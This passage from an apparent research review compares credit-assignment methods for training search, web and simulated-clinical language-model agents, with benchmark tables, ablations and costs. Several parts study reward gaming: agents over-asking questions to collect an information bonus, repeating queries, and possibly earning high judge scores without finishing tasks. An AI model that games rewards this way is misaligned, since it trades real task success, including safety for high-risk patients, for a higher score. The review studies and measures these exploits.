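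The FactAgent paper describes its reward as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. But the potential does not return to zero at the end, and the method credits each step only with its own change in potential. The theorem of Ng and colleagues therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Results on search questions

Wang and colleagues trained agents with three and seven billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions. ECA raised the smaller agent's average from 37.2% with GRPO to 38.2%, and the larger agent's from 37.8% to 42.6%. The larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the larger agent did barely better than the smaller one with GRPO. RLOO, another method that compares the results of whole attempts, reached 40.6% with the larger model, 2.1 points below ECA.

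In the smaller agent's training, about 40% of groups had no correct answer, and ECA provided a signal in 98% of them. A closely related version that credited only the words of the query, and not the reasoning that led to it, also provided a signal in 98% of these groups, but accuracy fell to 35.3%, below GRPO's. Spreading the first search's credit over the whole attempt gave 36.4%, and including an attempt in its own comparison group gave 36.0%. ECA's benefit therefore depends on design details that are easy to get wrong.

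*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) likewise found that credit for evidence works best when it goes only to the search that retrieved the evidence. The credit helped in groups with both right and wrong answers, as well as in groups where every attempt failed.

FactAgent averaged 51.2% with a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.5% when trained on outcomes alone. Part of this gap comes from the agent's design. It doesn't keep its full history, so it has to store facts, and training on outcomes alone did not make it better at storing the relevant ones. Search-R1, an agent that keeps its history and trains only on outcomes, reportedly averaged 43.2%. Raising the weight on FactAgent's step reward from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered its average from 51.2% to 45.2%. The developers chose 0.5 after comparing results on the same benchmarks.

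Two other methods for search agents also avoid rewarding the same evidence twice. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed list of the factual claims needed for each question, and a judge model credits the search that first supports each claim. *STAMP* (2026) credits the search that first returned evidence the agent later verified in the same attempt, whether or not the final answer was right.

### Questions to a simulated patient

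Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter medical model in three simulated tasks. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action, such as admitting the patient. Its reward is the value of that action, given the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 per question, so the benefit of each question has to be weighed against the penalty. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, Murphy and Saenz could also calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

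The training reward includes λ times the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the hidden condition. The evaluation leaves this term out, so an agent could not score well just by gathering information. The method is called credit-assignment GRPO, but it adds the information gained to the total reward for the dialogue, and GRPO gives every token in that dialogue the same advantage. The method therefore changes the agent's objective more than it changes how training divides credit among questions.

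The reductions in entropy add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. With a large enough λ, the agent gains by asking about anything informative, even if the answer would not change the treatment. Murphy and Saenz demonstrated this in a task about dosing a drug that prevents blood clots, with one training run per setting.

| λ | Questions per patient | Average reward in evaluation |
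|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best possible policy asks 2.77 questions on average. A useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33, so with λ at 0.1 the agent earns 0.033 for asking it, just above the penalty per question. With λ at 0.2, the agent earns more than twice the penalty and asks too many questions. The setting that produced about the right number of questions did not produce the highest reward, probably because asking helps little on this task.

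The credit helped more in emergency diagnosis, where Murphy and Saenz ran each training method three times. The average reward was 0.251 before reinforcement learning, 0.285 with ordinary GRPO and 0.313 with information credit, though the ranges for the two training methods overlap. For moderately ill patients, at least one of twelve attempts was nearly optimal in 38% of cases with GRPO and 67% with the credit. Even so, the agent asked an average of 2.1 questions, compared with 3.9 under the best policy. The evaluation included only two high-risk patients, too few to show whether the method is safer in emergencies.

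In the third task, deciding whether to renew a prescription, the agent first learned from good examples and asked 2.8 questions on average. GRPO then cut this to 1.3 and raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward on high-risk patients, where a mistake matters most, fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Information credit hardly helped, giving an average reward of 0.415 overall and 0.043 on high-risk patients.

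### Whether step credit can simply be asked for

Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, asks a judge about each step. Their conclusion that a judge can supply step credit, so that it need not be learned, has considerable support. In rooms where the agent had not trained, DM-PRM raised success from 63.7% to 92.9%. Most of the usual WebShop test goals also appear in training, but success also rose on a separate set of unseen goals, from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one training run per method.

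The judge also scored useful steps higher than others before the agent had learned anything. On a mixture of expert and random ALFWorld actions, it gave an average score of 0.92 for picking up an object named in the task and 0.07 for picking up any other object.

The designers still decided what to ask, and their ALFWorld question lists what counts as a useful step, such as opening a place that the agent has not searched, and what doesn't, such as handling an object that the task doesn't need. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted episodes whose correct steps they already knew. They therefore used step labels to select the question, though they trained no model on such labels. In a shorter ALFWorld test, success in new rooms fell from 82.9% to 77.1% with a different wording, again with one run each.

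The judge also receives the outcome of the attempt. In WebShop, it is asked to infer from that outcome whether the agent opened and bought the right product, so the credit it assigns depends partly on whether the attempt succeeded. In ALFWorld the outcome mattered less, explaining 7% of the variation in scores, compared with 39% for the kind of step.

GiGPO, which uses only the results of the attempts, achieved much of DM-PRM's improvement over GRPO. Comparing DM-PRM only with GRPO therefore also makes asking look more necessary than it is.

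| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

In familiar rooms, GiGPO scored 20.0 points higher than GRPO without using a judge, and DM-PRM, which uses one, scored 23.7 points higher. DM-PRM's lead over GiGPO was larger in new rooms and on WebShop, although GiGPO's WebShop results varied widely between runs. These experiments support the claim that a designer can get useful step credit without training a critic or PRM for the task, but they don't show that the designer can avoid defining a good step.

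### Checking the judge against outcomes

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trust the judge less. In their method, ProVer, the judge only suggests which part of a successful attempt made the difference:

1. Training selects groups with one, two or three successes in eight attempts and takes the shortest successful attempt.
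2. The judge compares it with the failures and picks a segment of up to four actions.
3. The current policy continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it.
4. If the success rate is higher after the segment, training adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the actions in the segment.

If two of the eight continuations started before the segment succeed and six of the eight started after it succeed, the segment gets a bonus of 0.5. If the difference is zero or negative, the attempt keeps its ordinary GRPO credit. This rule gives too much credit on average, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. If a useless segment leaves the chance of success at 25%, the second set of continuations will still do better by luck about 39% of the time. The segment's average bonus over all cases will be about 0.08.

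The team compared ProVer with CriticSearch, which uses the same judge model but turns the model's verdict on each action directly into credit. The table shows average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions.

| Method | Two-billion-parameter agent | Four-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer has continuations | 53.6% | 59.8% |
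| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer with random segments | – | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The judge's choice of segment mattered, since checking random segments gave no overall gain. Checking the judge's choice also gave better averages than using its verdicts directly, which is evidence against simply asking a judge to assign credit. But the comparison is not entirely fair to direct judgment, because Jung and colleagues limited CriticSearch to the groups that ProVer uses. ProVer needs a successful attempt to examine, so this excluded groups where every attempt failed, which DM-PRM does score.

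### Cost, exploitation and scale

The studies differ in how carefully they measured costs and looked for exploitation.

| Method | Standard for a good step | Cost measured | Protection or check against exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | Reference answer | No training times | No positive credit for finding nothing new; count of repeated queries |
| FactAgent | Results of the group | Time per update | No reward for restating a fact |
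| Information credit | Uncertainty about the patient | None | Audit of questions and actions |
| DM-PRM | Designer's question, applied by a judge | Time and judge charges | Comparison of step scores in failed and successful attempts |
| ProVer | Outcomes, for a segment the judge picks | Tokens, judge charges and time | Credit only for a measured gain in success |

On one set of ALFWorld tasks, a full run took 59.9 hours with DM-PRM and 69.9 hours with GRPO, because DM-PRM's judge took little time and the agent learned to finish tasks sooner. FactAgent's updates took 2.6% longer than GRPO's.

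ProVer generated 2% more text than GRPO on ALFWorld and 17% more on search questions, far less extra text than sampled credit needed in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. It limits the extra text by checking one segment in only some of the groups. But its updates took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on search questions, because the judge and the restored environments also take time. The comparison with extra GRPO attempts matched the number of attempts but not the update time.

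Wang and colleagues measured how often agents repeated a query, one kind of wasteful behavior. The untrained three-billion-parameter agent did so in 24% of its attempts. GRPO raised this to 42%, while the ECA agent remained at 25%. Murphy and Saenz looked for a wider range of shortcuts and found that agents often acted after a single question.

Fan and colleagues checked whether their agent had learned to get high scores from the judge without completing tasks. Failed attempts almost never had a higher average step score than a typical successful one. However, the check covered only the first 25 of 150 rounds, and the judge's input already showed which attempts had failed. The agent's high success rate at the end of training is stronger evidence that no serious exploit had developed by then.

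The agents in these five studies have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and stronger agents have less room to improve after training with GRPO. Jung and colleagues' four-billion-parameter agent completed 93.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GRPO alone, which left little room for ProVer to improve on it, and ProVer added 4.5 points. Larger models are therefore unlikely to gain more than 20 points on that benchmark.

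All five studies also train in simulators or on fixed document collections, where a program can check the result. Tao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on a fixed collection, then tested it on the open web. It correctly answered 12.9% of the questions in BrowseComp, compared with 42.6% in BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection.
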